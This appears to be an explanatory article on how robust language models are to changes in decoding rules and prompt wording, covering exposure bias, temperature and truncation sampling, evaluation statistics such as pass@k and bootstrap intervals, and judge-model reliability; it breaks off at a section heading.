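# Robustness of language models to changes in decoding and in their input

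## How a language model is trained and how it is run

A large language model is a neural network that estimates which piece of text comes next, given the text so far. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. During training, the model predicts existing text, most of it written by people. In use, it continues a prompt that may resemble little in its training data, and its own output becomes part of the text it continues. The words are chosen by a rule that training did not set. Robustness researchers study how much a model's output worsens when that rule or the prompt changes.

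### Next-token probabilities and the training loss

Models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary at somewhere between ten thousand and a hundred thousand of them. For any prefix, meaning all the text before the token in question, the network computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. A function by the name of softmax then turns the scores, or logits, into probabilities that add up to one:

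$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

An exponential is never zero, so every token has some probability after every prefix, even where it would make little sense. The many tokens with very low probability form the tail.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only four tokens and, after the prefix "The ferry leaves at", gives "noon" a probability of 0.50, "six" 0.30, "dawn" 0.15 and "least" 0.05. "Least" is a valid continuation because the full sentence could be "The ferry leaves at least twice a day".

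The probability of a longer text follows from the chain rule, which multiplies the next-token probabilities together:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

If "noon" has probability 0.50 and a full stop has probability 0.6 after it, then "noon" plus a full stop has probability 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.30. This rule is exact, so every distribution over texts has a next-token predictor that could reproduce it exactly, as *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) points out. Training may or may not find that predictor.

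Training lowers a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next, summed over the text:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, which training adjusts in small steps over a very large body of text. The ferry example adds −ln 0.50 ≈ 0.69 to the loss if the training text continues with "noon" and −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.00 if it continues with "least". Researchers often report the perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

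The training loss grows without limit as the probability of a token that does occur approaches zero, but it barely increases when the model gives a little probability to tokens that never occur. Training therefore tends to spread probability too widely, and Aboulalaâ interprets the common practice of excluding the least likely tokens during decoding as a correction for this.

### Teacher forcing and exposure bias

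At every step of training, the prefix is the true text. If the training sentence is "The ferry leaves at noon from pier two", the model predicts "noon" from the first four words and then predicts "from" with "noon" in the prefix, even if it had given "noon" a very low probability. This is called teacher forcing, a term that Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, trace to Williams and Zipser in 1989. Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, observes that the use of true prefixes follows directly from applying the chain rule and then maximizing the probability of the training text.

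During generation, the model produces a token, appends it to the prefix, predicts again from the longer prefix, and continues until it produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. Bachmann and Nagarajan compare this procedure with training. Let $p$ be the prompt, $r$ the true response and $\hat r$ the generated one. Training concerns the probability of $r_i$ given $p$ and $r_{<i}$, the true response up to that point, while generation draws $\hat r_i$ given $p$ and $\hat r_{<i}$. If the model draws "least" after "The ferry leaves at", it makes its next prediction from "The ferry leaves at least", without replacing "least" with the true token, "noon".

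Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) warned in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* that an early mistake becomes part of the input and may put the model in a situation unlike any from its training, where further mistakes follow quickly. Later that year, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named the problem exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, meaning the mismatch that arises because a model sees only true text during training and never its own predictions. Both groups worked on tasks such as image captioning and translation, using recurrent networks, which are older and much smaller than the models in use today.

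In their account, the prefixes differ between training and use by construction, but it is an empirical hypothesis that this difference does noticeable harm and that the harm grows with length. The early evidence was ambiguous. When Bengio and colleagues tried scheduled sampling, their remedy, on sentence parsing, scores rose, but they could not tell whether it had reduced the mismatch or only overfitting. Schmidt calls teacher forcing the cause "(if any)" and exposure bias the symptom, and argues that the underlying problem is ordinary failure to generalize. A model with enough capacity could match the training distribution under teacher forcing, and the prefixes it generated would then follow the same distribution as the true ones. Arora and colleagues defend the claim that the mismatch does harm, though they introduce it as an "often-repeated hypothesis" and report an active debate over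 its importance.

Bachmann and Nagarajan show that teacher forcing can also cause poor generation by failing to teach the right next token, even after true prefixes. In their test, the model receives a shuffled list of the edges of a star-shaped graph, in which several paths run out from a center, and must name the path to a given endpoint. Once the first step of the true answer is in the prefix, the model can read each later step off the edge list. The model learns this shortcut during training and doesn't learn the one hard decision, which path to take at the start. Because it then predicts badly even on the distribution it trained on, exposure bias cannot explain the failure.

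### Training after the first phase

Developers train today's deployed models further, and only part of this training uses teacher forcing. In instruction tuning, they collect prompts with good answers and train on them with the same next-token loss. The prefixes still come from the training data rather than the model's own output, and *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that this stage leaves the mismatch between training and generation unchanged.

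Reinforcement learning instead trains the model on prefixes it generated itself. The model generates a whole answer, a scoring procedure assigns it a reward, and the update makes highly rewarded answers more probable. Ranzato and colleagues built an early version in 2015, using word overlap between the output and a reference text as the reward. They started from a teacher-forced model and gradually let it rely on its own predictions, because learning from random output would have been hopeless with a vocabulary of ten thousand words.

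A related method is on-policy distillation, in which a student model trains on its own generated text with corrections from a stronger teacher model. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) presents it as a direct answer to exposure bias. However, *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) found a "reversed exposure bias" in experiments with two large teachers and a student of about four billion parameters. The teachers had to judge prefixes unlike their own writing and consistently gave the student's tokens low probability, which left little useful guidance.

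Deployed models are therefore trained with pure teacher forcing only in the first phases, so results from models trained only that way may not apply to them. Training on text the model wrote itself does not guarantee robustness either, because the model wrote that text under particular settings and from particular prompts, and a user may change both.

### Decoding rules

At each step, the network outputs a set of probabilities. Decoding is the procedure that turns them into text. It happens outside the network, so anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) can change the decoding procedure without retraining the model.

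Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, without any randomness, so in the ferry example it always writes "noon". Because it looks only one step ahead, it can miss the most probable text. Beam search partly fixes this. With a width of 2, it keeps the two most probable partial texts, here "noon" (0.50) and "six" (0.30), extends both, and again keeps the best two. Suppose the most likely token after "noon" has probability 0.4 and the most likely after "six" has probability 0.9. The text that starts with "six" then has probability 0.27, against 0.20 for the one that starts with "noon". Beam search finds the more probable text, which greedy decoding misses because it has already chosen "noon". Beam search's computing time grows in proportion to the width.

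Plain sampling draws from all tokens in proportion to their probabilities. By the chain rule, drawing one token at a time this way gives an exact sample from the model's distribution over whole texts, so plain sampling shows what the model has learned, including the tail of unlikely tokens. Aboulalaâ illustrates the drawback by assuming that the tail holds 3% of the probability at each step, which makes the chance of drawing at least one tail token over 500 tokens almost 100%. He adds that one such token derails everything after it. The arithmetic is correct under his assumption, but the claim about derailing is a strong form of the exposure-bias hypothesis.

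Temperature reshapes the probabilities before the draw. With temperature $T$,

$$p_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

which amounts to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and as $T$ approaches zero the rule turns into greedy decoding. A temperature above 1 flattens it. No token ever drops out entirely.

Truncation samplers do remove tokens. They leave a candidate set, rescale its probabilities so that they add up to one, and draw from it. Three rules are in wide use:

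- Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, introduced it.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed it and suggest a fraction between 0.05 and 0.1.

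Applied to the ferry example, the rules give these chances of writing each token, rounded to two decimals:

| Rule | noon | six | dawn | least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (temperature 1) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0 |
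| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Temperature 2, then top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 discards nothing here, because its cutoff is 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05, exactly the probability of "least". The bottom row shows why the order of operations matters. At temperature 2 the three leading tokens add up to only 0.88, short of the 0.9 that top-p requires, so top-p also keeps "least", now with more than twice its original probability. Aboulalaâ gives the conventional order as temperature first, then top-k, then top-p, and Nguyen and colleagues also apply min-p after temperature. A report that an experiment used "top-p 0.9" is therefore hard to interpret without the temperature.

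The rules also respond differently to the model's confidence. After "The capital of France is", a top-k rule with $k$ = 50 keeps 49 tokens besides the right one, while after the opening words of a story the same rule may cut off good continuations. Top-p and min-p both adjust the number of tokens they keep, but in different ways. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a sentence about rainbows and the dispersion of "light", where the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%. At temperature 3, that probability falls to 34.4%. Top-p then keeps "water", "moisture" and other poor candidates, whereas min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight".

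The step-by-step rules have a common structure. In *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) derive greedy decoding, temperature, top-k and top-p from one problem: choose the distribution over tokens that maximises expected score minus a penalty on its shape, subject to limits on which tokens it may include. With no penalty and no limits, the solution is greedy decoding. A penalty on low entropy, or too much certainty, gives sampling with a temperature.

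Developers of closed models have begun to remove these controls. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on hard mathematical or reasoning tasks. Anthropic told users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set temperature or top-p, but not both. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, and the blogger Schmalbach reports the same of Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. Outsiders cannot run decoding experiments on models that ignore these settings, which is one reason most published experiments use open-weight models.

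### Three kinds of change, and what counts as robust

A user or developer can change the decoding rule without changing the prompt. A model is robust to such changes if, across a stated range of settings, its answers stay correct and its long texts stay coherent and reach an end, even if the wording differs each time.

A user can also reword or reformat a prompt without changing its meaning, for instance by asking "What time does the ferry go?" instead of "When does the ferry leave?" A robust model gives the correct answer equally often for both.

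Changing the problem itself is a harder test, because the model has to work out a new answer. If the question becomes "The noon ferry is cancelled; when is the next one?", a model that still answers "noon" is consistent but wrong. Here robustness means that the model stays accurate on problems that are rarer, longer or altered in their details. Some loss of accuracy may be fair, since a longer problem can be more difficult for people too.

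Rewording and new problems are both forms of input shift, a difference between the prompts a model gets in use and those it was trained or tested on. Input shift changes the part of the prefix that the user writes, while a new decoding rule changes the part that the model writes. A new decoding rule also changes which token comes out, even where the model's probabilities are exactly right.

Varied output is not in itself a failure. Holtzman and colleagues distinguish directed generation, such as translation, where the input tightly limits the output, from open-ended generation, such as storytelling, where many continuations are acceptable. Perplexity gives a rough measure of this difference. In early experiments by Bengio and colleagues, models had a perplexity of about 7 on image captions, which can take many valid forms, and 1.1 on parse trees, where most sentences have a single right answer.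 Aboulalaâ argues that if a continuation is right in 45% of similar contexts, a model that writes it 45% of the time is behaving correctly, and one that writes it every time uses it too often. Two different stories from the same prompt are therefore not evidence of a fault, but if a model gives two different answers to a sum, at least one is wrong.

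## How robustness is measured across settings

In a complete test of robustness, researchers write each item (a question or task) in several prompt versions, run every version under several decoding settings, and sample several answers for each combination. With 100 items, 20 versions of each, four temperatures, and ten samples per combination, a single model produces 80,000 answers.

Because testing every combination of factors takes many runs, most studies vary some factors and fix the rest. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, kept one prompt per task and varied the decoding. The main experiment ran 100 items once under greedy decoding and three times under each combination of seven sampling rules and three temperatures, for 64 answers per item. Across seven models, most of them stored at four levels of numerical precision, the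 total was 185,600 answers.

*DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) varies the prompt instead. It combines six ways of labelling the options in a multiple-choice question, seven separators between them, six ways of ordering them, 13 phrasings of the instruction, and either no worked examples or five. This gives 6,552 versions of every question, and the dataset holds more than 250 million answers.

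The choice of input versions limits what a robustness test can show. *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (2026) uses three families of changes that preserve meaning: social register (such as politeness), surface noise (such as odd spacing or capitals), and sentence structure. Its premise is that a model may be stable under one family but not another, so a good result on typing errors is little evidence that the model is stable when politeness changes.

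### Scores for prompts and decoding settings

For item $i$, prompt version $j$, decoding setting $d$ and draw $r$, let $Y_{ijdr}$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. With $N$ items and $R$ draws, the score of one prompt version under one decoding setting is

$$S_{jd} = \frac{1}{NR}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{r=1}^{R} Y_{ijdr}$$

Five measures summarize how the model behaves as $j$ or $d$ changes:

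- The mean is the average of the scores over the prompt versions or settings.
- The worst case is the lowest of them.
- The spread is the highest score minus the lowest.
- Retention is the score under a changed condition divided by the score under the reference condition.
- The rate of changed answers is the share of items on which the answer differs between two conditions.

If three versions of a prompt score 80%, 76% and 60%, the mean is 72%, the worst case is 60% and the spread is 20 points. If the 80% version is the reference, the 60% version has a retention of 0.75.

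The worst case and the spread depend on extreme scores. Adding another prompt version can widen the spread but never narrow it, so spreads from studies with different numbers of versions aren't comparable. Quantiles are less sensitive to the number of versions. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, suggest the median for typical performance, the 5% quantile for a user with no skill in writing prompts, and the 95% quantile for an expert.

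Two losses that are similar in points can differ widely in retention, the fraction of the original score that remains. In one of La Rosa's checks, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 lowered the score of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, from 74.0% to 42.7% on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K. On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, the score fell from 38.0% to 5.3%. The losses are nearly equal, at 31 and 33 points, but retention is 0.58 on GSM8K and 0.14 on MMLU-Pro.

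The rate of changed answers can reveal instability that doesn't show up in average accuracy. A model can score 70% with each of two prompts but answer different items correctly. However, answers also change between repeated draws from the same prompt. If a model has a 70% chance of answering each item correctly, two draws differ in correctness on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the items on average. Researchers therefore need to compare the rate of change between two prompts with the rate between repeated draws from one prompt.

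### Scores for repeated draws

An average over draws can hide very different behavior. For example, two models can both score 70% when one has a 70% chance of solving each item and the other always solves the same 70% of items and never the rest.

Two scores separate them. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is correct, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ are correct. Suppose researchers draw $n$ answers to an item, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and find $c$ correct ones. They can estimate both scores by counting the possible selections of $k$ answers from the $n$, then averaging over items:

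$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right] \qquad \text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, credit the formula on the right to Yao and colleagues and extend it to cases in between. Their score, G-Pass@k, requires at least a fraction $\tau$ of the $k$ answers to be correct:

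$$\text{G-Pass@}k_\tau = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=\lceil \tau k\rceil}^{k} \frac{\binom{c}{j}\binom{n-c}{k-j}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

With $\tau$ = 1 this is pass^k, and as $\tau$ approaches zero it becomes pass@k. For $k$ = 5, the two models compare as follows:

| Requirement | Uniform model | Split model |
|---|---|---|
| Average over single draws | 70% | 70% |
| At least 1 of 5 correct (pass@5) | 99.8% | 70% |
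| At least 3 of 5 correct ($\tau$ = 0.6) | 83.7% | 70% |
| At least 4 of 5 correct ($\tau$ = 0.8) | 52.8% | 70% |
| All 5 correct (pass^5) | 16.8% | 70% |

Which model is better depends on the use. A programmer who can test five candidate programs and keep one that works would prefer the uniform model. A company that runs the same task unattended every day would probably prefer the split model, because the company can find out in advance which tasks will fail.

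Liu and colleagues also define a summary score, mG-Pass@k, which averages the scores for all thresholds above one half. For $k = 16$, it averages the eight scores that require at least 9, 10, ..., 16 correct answers. The uniform model would get about 40% and the split model 70%.

The choice of score can change which of two real models ranks higher. In 2024, Liu and colleagues drew 48 answers per problem on LiveMathBench, a set of competition and examination problems. GPT-4o scored higher than Mistral Large with greedy decoding (44.8% against 41.6%) but lower on pass^16 (22.2% against 32.9%). On one subset, QwQ-32B-Preview scored 88.4% on pass@16, 27.3% with greedy decoding and 11.7% on pass^16. That subset seems to hold only about eleven problems, however, since the greedy scores of all nine models on it are multiples of one eleventh.

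Liu and colleagues treat the drop from greedy accuracy to pass^16 as a sign of instability. Some drop is unavoidable, because pass^k can never exceed the average over single draws, and it falls further below that average with each item the model solves only some of the time. The drop is most informative when two models have similar averages, as GPT-4o and Mistral Large did.

### How chance inflates spread

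Even prompts that work equally well will get different scores. Suppose the uniform model answers 100 items once. The standard error of its score, meaning the typical distance from the true 70%, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.046$$

or 4.6 points. If ten equivalent prompts each get a fresh set of answers, their scores scatter around 70% with this standard error. For ten values from a bell curve, the expected distance between the highest and the lowest is about 3.08 standard errors, which here comes to 14 points. The best of the ten would score about 77% on average, though it is no better than the others.

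The expected spread grows with the number of prompts and shrinks with the number of answers per prompt:

| Equivalent prompts | 100 answers each | 1,000 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 points | 2 points |
| 5 | 11 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 14 points | 4 points |
| 100 | 23 points | 7 points |

The split model would show no spread in this test because it gives the same results every time. Spread comes from items that a model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) notes that a single draw is noisiest when the probability of success is near one half.

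Greedy decoding removes this randomness, but chance can still affect a comparison between prompts. Rewording a prompt can change the model's answer to an item when two answers are almost tied, and with 100 items these changes may happen to favor one prompt. The resulting difference in score is real for those 100 items but may disappear on others.

Maia Polo and colleagues ran 15 open-weight models with 100 prompt templates on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, and report an average spread of around 10 points within a subject for most models. Subjects have about 250 questions on average, so for a uniform model that samples its answers, chance alone would produce a spread of about 15 points across 100 templates. Real models are less random than that, but the 10-point spread is hard to interpret without an estimate of the noise.

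The widest range in *DOVE* is OLMo's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, which runs from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt. With 100 items per score and more than 6,500 prompt versions, chance could explain a spread of about 38 points at most. The order of the options may be one cause. Some versions always put the correct option first, so a model that always picked the first option would score 100% on them and close to zero on versions that put the correct option last.

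Small tests also make it hard to choose a prompt. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changed from one evaluation to the next, especially with few items. It recommends ranking prompts by a lower confidence bound, which is the score minus a margin for uncertainty, so that a high score based on little evidence doesn't automatically put a prompt first.

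### Separating real differences from noise

Resampling by item, a form of the bootstrap, gives a realistic margin of error. With La Rosa's 50 items per task, the procedure draws 50 items at random, allowing repeats, keeps all answers to each chosen item together, and recalculates the score. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated scores form a 95% confidence interval.

Keeping each item's answers together matters because repeated draws on one item are not independent evidence about other items. With ten draws on each of 100 items, the split model produces 1,000 answers. Treating them as independent would give a standard error of 1.4 points. But nine of the ten answers to each item add no information, so the uncertainty about the model's performance on a fresh set of items is still 4.6 points.

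When two prompts or settings run on the same items, a paired comparison is more precise than a comparison of two averages. A simple version ignores the items on which both succeed or both fail and counts the wins and losses on the rest. Suppose one prompt scores 74 out of 100 and another scores 66. If they disagree on ten items and the better prompt wins nine, equally good prompts would produce a result at least this lopsided only about 2% of the time. If they disagree on 40 items and the better prompt wins 24, the figure is about 27%. The eight-point difference is therefore good evidence for a better prompt only in the first case. With several draws per item, researchers can take the difference between the two prompts' average scores on each item, then resample the items to estimate the uncertainty.

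A study that makes many comparisons will find some differences by chance. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the accepted error rate by the number of comparisons. It is too strict when the comparisons share items and models, because their errors are then correlated. La Rosa compared truncation samplers with plain temperature sampling 96 times on models whose accuracy held up at ordinary temperatures, resampled all the differences jointly, and recorded the largest one each time. The largest observed gain was 3.3 points, and the upper bound on the largest gain overall was 9.0 points. One of the 96 separate 95% intervals lay above zero, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. The data therefore show no evidence of a gain on these models, although a gain of several points remains possible.

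### Estimating a distribution over prompts

Any fixed set of prompts is a sample from the many wordings that users might choose. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, therefore estimate the mean and the variance of the score over all equivalent prompts. They call a sample of $n$ prompts reliable if, for each of the two quantities,

$$P\big(|\mu(\text{sample}) - \mu(\text{all prompts})| > \varepsilon\big) < \delta$$

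and suggest $\varepsilon$ = 0.01 and $\delta$ = 0.1. The estimated mean should then be within one point of the truth at least 90% of the time.

To find the necessary $n$, they run a reference model on 100 prompt versions and treat the result as the truth. They then draw smaller and smaller samples from the 100 to find the smallest that still meets the margin. The number varied with the model and the dataset, but the number for Llama-3.1-8B, which is cheap to run, was a safe upper limit for the larger Llama-3.3-70B. Across five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score ranges often overlapped so much that the choice of prompt could change the ranking.

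The method has two weaknesses. A margin of 0.01 is strict for the mean but loose for the variance. If the scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, their variance is only 0.0025, so even an estimated variance of zero would pass. And because the smaller samples come from the same 100 runs, the error must shrink to zero as $n$ approaches 100, even if those 100 versions don't represent all the wordings in use.

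The observed variance also includes noise from the draws, which researchers can subtract. If the scores for ten prompts have a standard deviation of 6 points and each score has a standard error of 4.6 points, the variance due to the prompts themselves is about 36 − 21 = 15, which corresponds to a standard deviation of just under 4 points.

PromptEval, the method of Maia Polo and colleagues, reduces the cost by running only a small share of all combinations of prompt and item. It fills in the rest with a model from educational testing:

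$$P(Y_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ measures how well prompt $i$ works and $\beta_j$ measures how difficult item $j$ is. The procedure spreads the runs evenly over prompts and items, fits both sets of parameters, predicts the missing results, and computes the quantiles from the completed table. On MMLU, it accurately estimated quantiles across 100 templates using as much computation as two ordinary evaluations. The median usually needed only 200 answers, but extreme quantiles needed more, which is a drawback when measuring worst-case performance.

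The formula assumes that a better prompt helps on every item. If a wording helps with arithmetic but hurts with history, the predictions for missing results won't reflect this. Full data such as *DOVE* let researchers check such assumptions. Habba and colleagues isolated the effect of each choice by averaging over all the others, and found that the phrasing of the instruction alone changed a Mistral model's accuracy by 8 points. Each average covers hundreds of versions, so noise from individual draws is unlikely to explain the difference.

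### Testing whether temperature makes a prompt change worse

A reworded prompt might do little harm at a low temperature and much more at a high one. To test this, researchers need four conditions on the same items: the original and the reworded prompt, each at both temperatures. For each item they calculate the loss from rewording at the high temperature and subtract the loss at the low temperature:

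$$D_i = \big(S_i^{\text{orig, high}} - S_i^{\text{reworded, high}}\big) - \big(S_i^{\text{orig, low}} - S_i^{\text{reworded, low}}\big)$$

They then average $D_i$ over the items and resample the items to get an interval. If the whole interval lies above zero, the rewording does more harm at the high temperature. Testing the loss separately at each temperature cannot replace this test, because the loss may be statistically significant at one temperature and not at the other even when the two losses hardly differ.

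The test needs a lot of data because the noise in four scores adds up. With the uniform model, 100 items and one draw per condition, the standard error of the average is about 9 points, so a difference would have to be about 18 points to stand out from the noise. Ten draws per condition reduce the standard error to about 3 points if the rewording affects all items similarly.

The result can also depend on the scale. Suppose rewording lowers the score from 80% to 72% at the low temperature and from 40% to 34% at the high one. The loss at the high temperature is smaller when measured in points (6 against 8) but larger when measured by retention (0.85 against 0.90). Researchers should choose the scale based on what matters in use, before they see the results.

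La Rosa applied the same check to the software that runs the model. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, Llama-3.1-8B lost 13 points more on GSM8K in one inference engine than in another, though the two engines also stored the weights in different 8-bit formats. The confidence intervals for such comparisons were about 20 points wide, so the check confirms that the loss occurs in both engines but only roughly measures the difference.

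### Scoring open-ended text

Researchers score stories and essays on properties of the text instead of correctness. Perplexity is a poor measure here because it measures how well a model predicts what comes next in existing text, so it does not capture errors that accumulate as the model continues its own text.

Repetition is the easiest property to measure. A common score is the share of word sequences of a given length that occurred earlier in the same text:

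$$\text{repetition}_n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-word sequences}}{\text{number of all } n\text{-word sequences}}$$

"The ferry leaves the ferry leaves the ferry leaves" contains eight two-word sequences, five of which repeat earlier ones, so its repetition score for $n$ = 2 is 62.5%. Longer texts repeat more sequences even when they are well written, so comparisons need texts of similar length. A low score does not guarantee quality, since random text rarely repeats a sequence.

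MAUVE compares a collection of model texts with a collection of human texts. A language model first converts every text into a list of numbers that represents its content and style, and an algorithm groups similar texts into clusters. The share of human texts in each cluster gives a distribution $P$, and the share of model texts gives $Q$. MAUVE then mixes the two in varying proportions, $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$, and plots a curve of the points

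$$\left(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R_\lambda)}\right)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, and $c$ is a scaling constant. The first coordinate falls if the model writes texts that people rarely write, such as garbled ones. The second falls if the model fails to produce kinds of text that people do write. The area under the curve lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means a closer match. It depends on the language model and the number of clusters, so values from differently configured tests are not comparable. It also describes only the collection and cannot identify a bad individual text.

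Many researchers now use another language model to judge the texts. The judge receives a text and an instruction such as "rate the helpfulness from 1 to 10". It has its own prompt and decoding settings, and it also lacks robustness.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how much the wording of a judging prompt affects the ratings. They took established judging prompts, produced four rewordings of each, and had people confirm that the task stayed the same. For example, the judge had to decide whether a response was "understandable" in one version and "clear and easy to comprehend" in another. Five judge models then rated the same texts with each version at a temperature close to zero.

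They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When the judges rated the same texts five times with an unchanged prompt, kappa was 0.89. Human raters who worked with the reworded instructions reached 0.80. With reworded prompts, the judges' kappa was far lower, at 0.24 according to the paper's text, although the averages in its main table come to 0.40.

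Raising the judges' temperature to 0.7 reduced kappa to 0.39, even though the prompt was unchanged. Resampling at an ordinary temperature can therefore change a judgment about as much as rewording the prompt. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) tests for this sampling noise by having the judge score exact duplicates of the same item.

Disagreement about single texts need not change the overall conclusion. On three datasets with human ratings, Subasic and colleagues found that the best wording improved the correlation with those ratings by at most 0.02 over the default. The effect on rankings varied by task. When judges rated the correctness of four models' answers to factual questions, a model's rank differed in 43% of the comparisons between prompt versions. For one set of dialogues, the ranking never changed. Maia Polo and colleagues had earlier given GPT-4o-mini 100 different judging prompts,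 and the ranking of four models changed in 36% of them. Those four had similar abilities, so small shifts were enough to reorder them.

Averaging over several judging prompts reduces the noise. Subasic and colleagues got the highest correlation with human ratings from a rule that requires more than half of the prompts to agree. On tasks with more than two possible ratings, only 59% of the texts had such a majority. When they averaged the ratings for the remaining texts, the combined rule did better than averaging alone on only one of the three datasets. Adding more judgments does not remove a bias that all the prompts share, such as a preference for long answers. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* adds that such a bias is hard to estimate without correct labels, which the judge is meant to replace.

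### What researchers should report

Only 16% of 445 benchmark articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to a review cited by Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) in *EvalSafetyGap*. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) proposes that researchers report the average quality, the variation between runs, and the precision of both estimates. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) recommends collecting 4 to 16 answers per item, reporting relative losses under rewording, and publishing the individual answers so that others can reanalyze them.

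Readers also need to know the exact conditions, since each of these can change the result:

- The prompt template, including any text that the software adds. The template of the Llama models inserts the date of the run, for instance. The grading rule belongs here too, because a rule that rejects correct answers in an unexpected format can exaggerate sensitivity to the prompt.
- The temperature. *Stochastic CHAOS* warns that the ranking of models can change between greedy decoding and sampling.
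- The truncation rule and the order in which it and the temperature apply. The engine llama.cpp truncates first by default, while La Rosa's main tests applied the temperature first. Reversing the order changed accuracy by at most 4 points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. The same engine applies top-k, top-p and min-p by default unless the user overrides them, so setting only the temperature does not give plain sampling.
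- The token limit and the share of answers that reached it. In La Rosa's tests, OLMo-3 hit the limit of 1,024 tokens on 47% of its MMLU-Pro answers even at temperature 0.7. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) found that removing a limit of 512 tokens per message in a debate test produced a very different ranking of 15 models, with a correlation of only 0.21 between the two rankings.
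- The inference engine, its version and the numerical precision of the weights. La Rosa cites a comparison of five engines in which scores differed even under greedy decoding.
- The number of items and of draws per item, since answers can vary between runs even at fixed settings. *SafeLLM4SE* advises choosing the number of draws from the precision required, instead of following a fixed rule such as 100 runs.

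If a model lacks one of these settings, the report should name the substitute. OpenAI's o1 models had no temperature setting, so Liu and colleagues used the average score over 20 draws instead of a greedy score and marked the affected results in their tables.

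## What theory says about errors building up over a long text

If a model picks a wrong token 1% of the time, a text of 100 tokens has a 0.99^100 ≈ 37% chance of containing no error. For 1,000 tokens, the chance is about 0.004%. In general, with an error rate of $e$ per token, the share of $n$-token texts without an error is $(1-e)^n$, which approaches zero as texts get longer, however small $e$ is. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made this argument in 2023 against models that write one token at a time.

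### What the simple argument assumes

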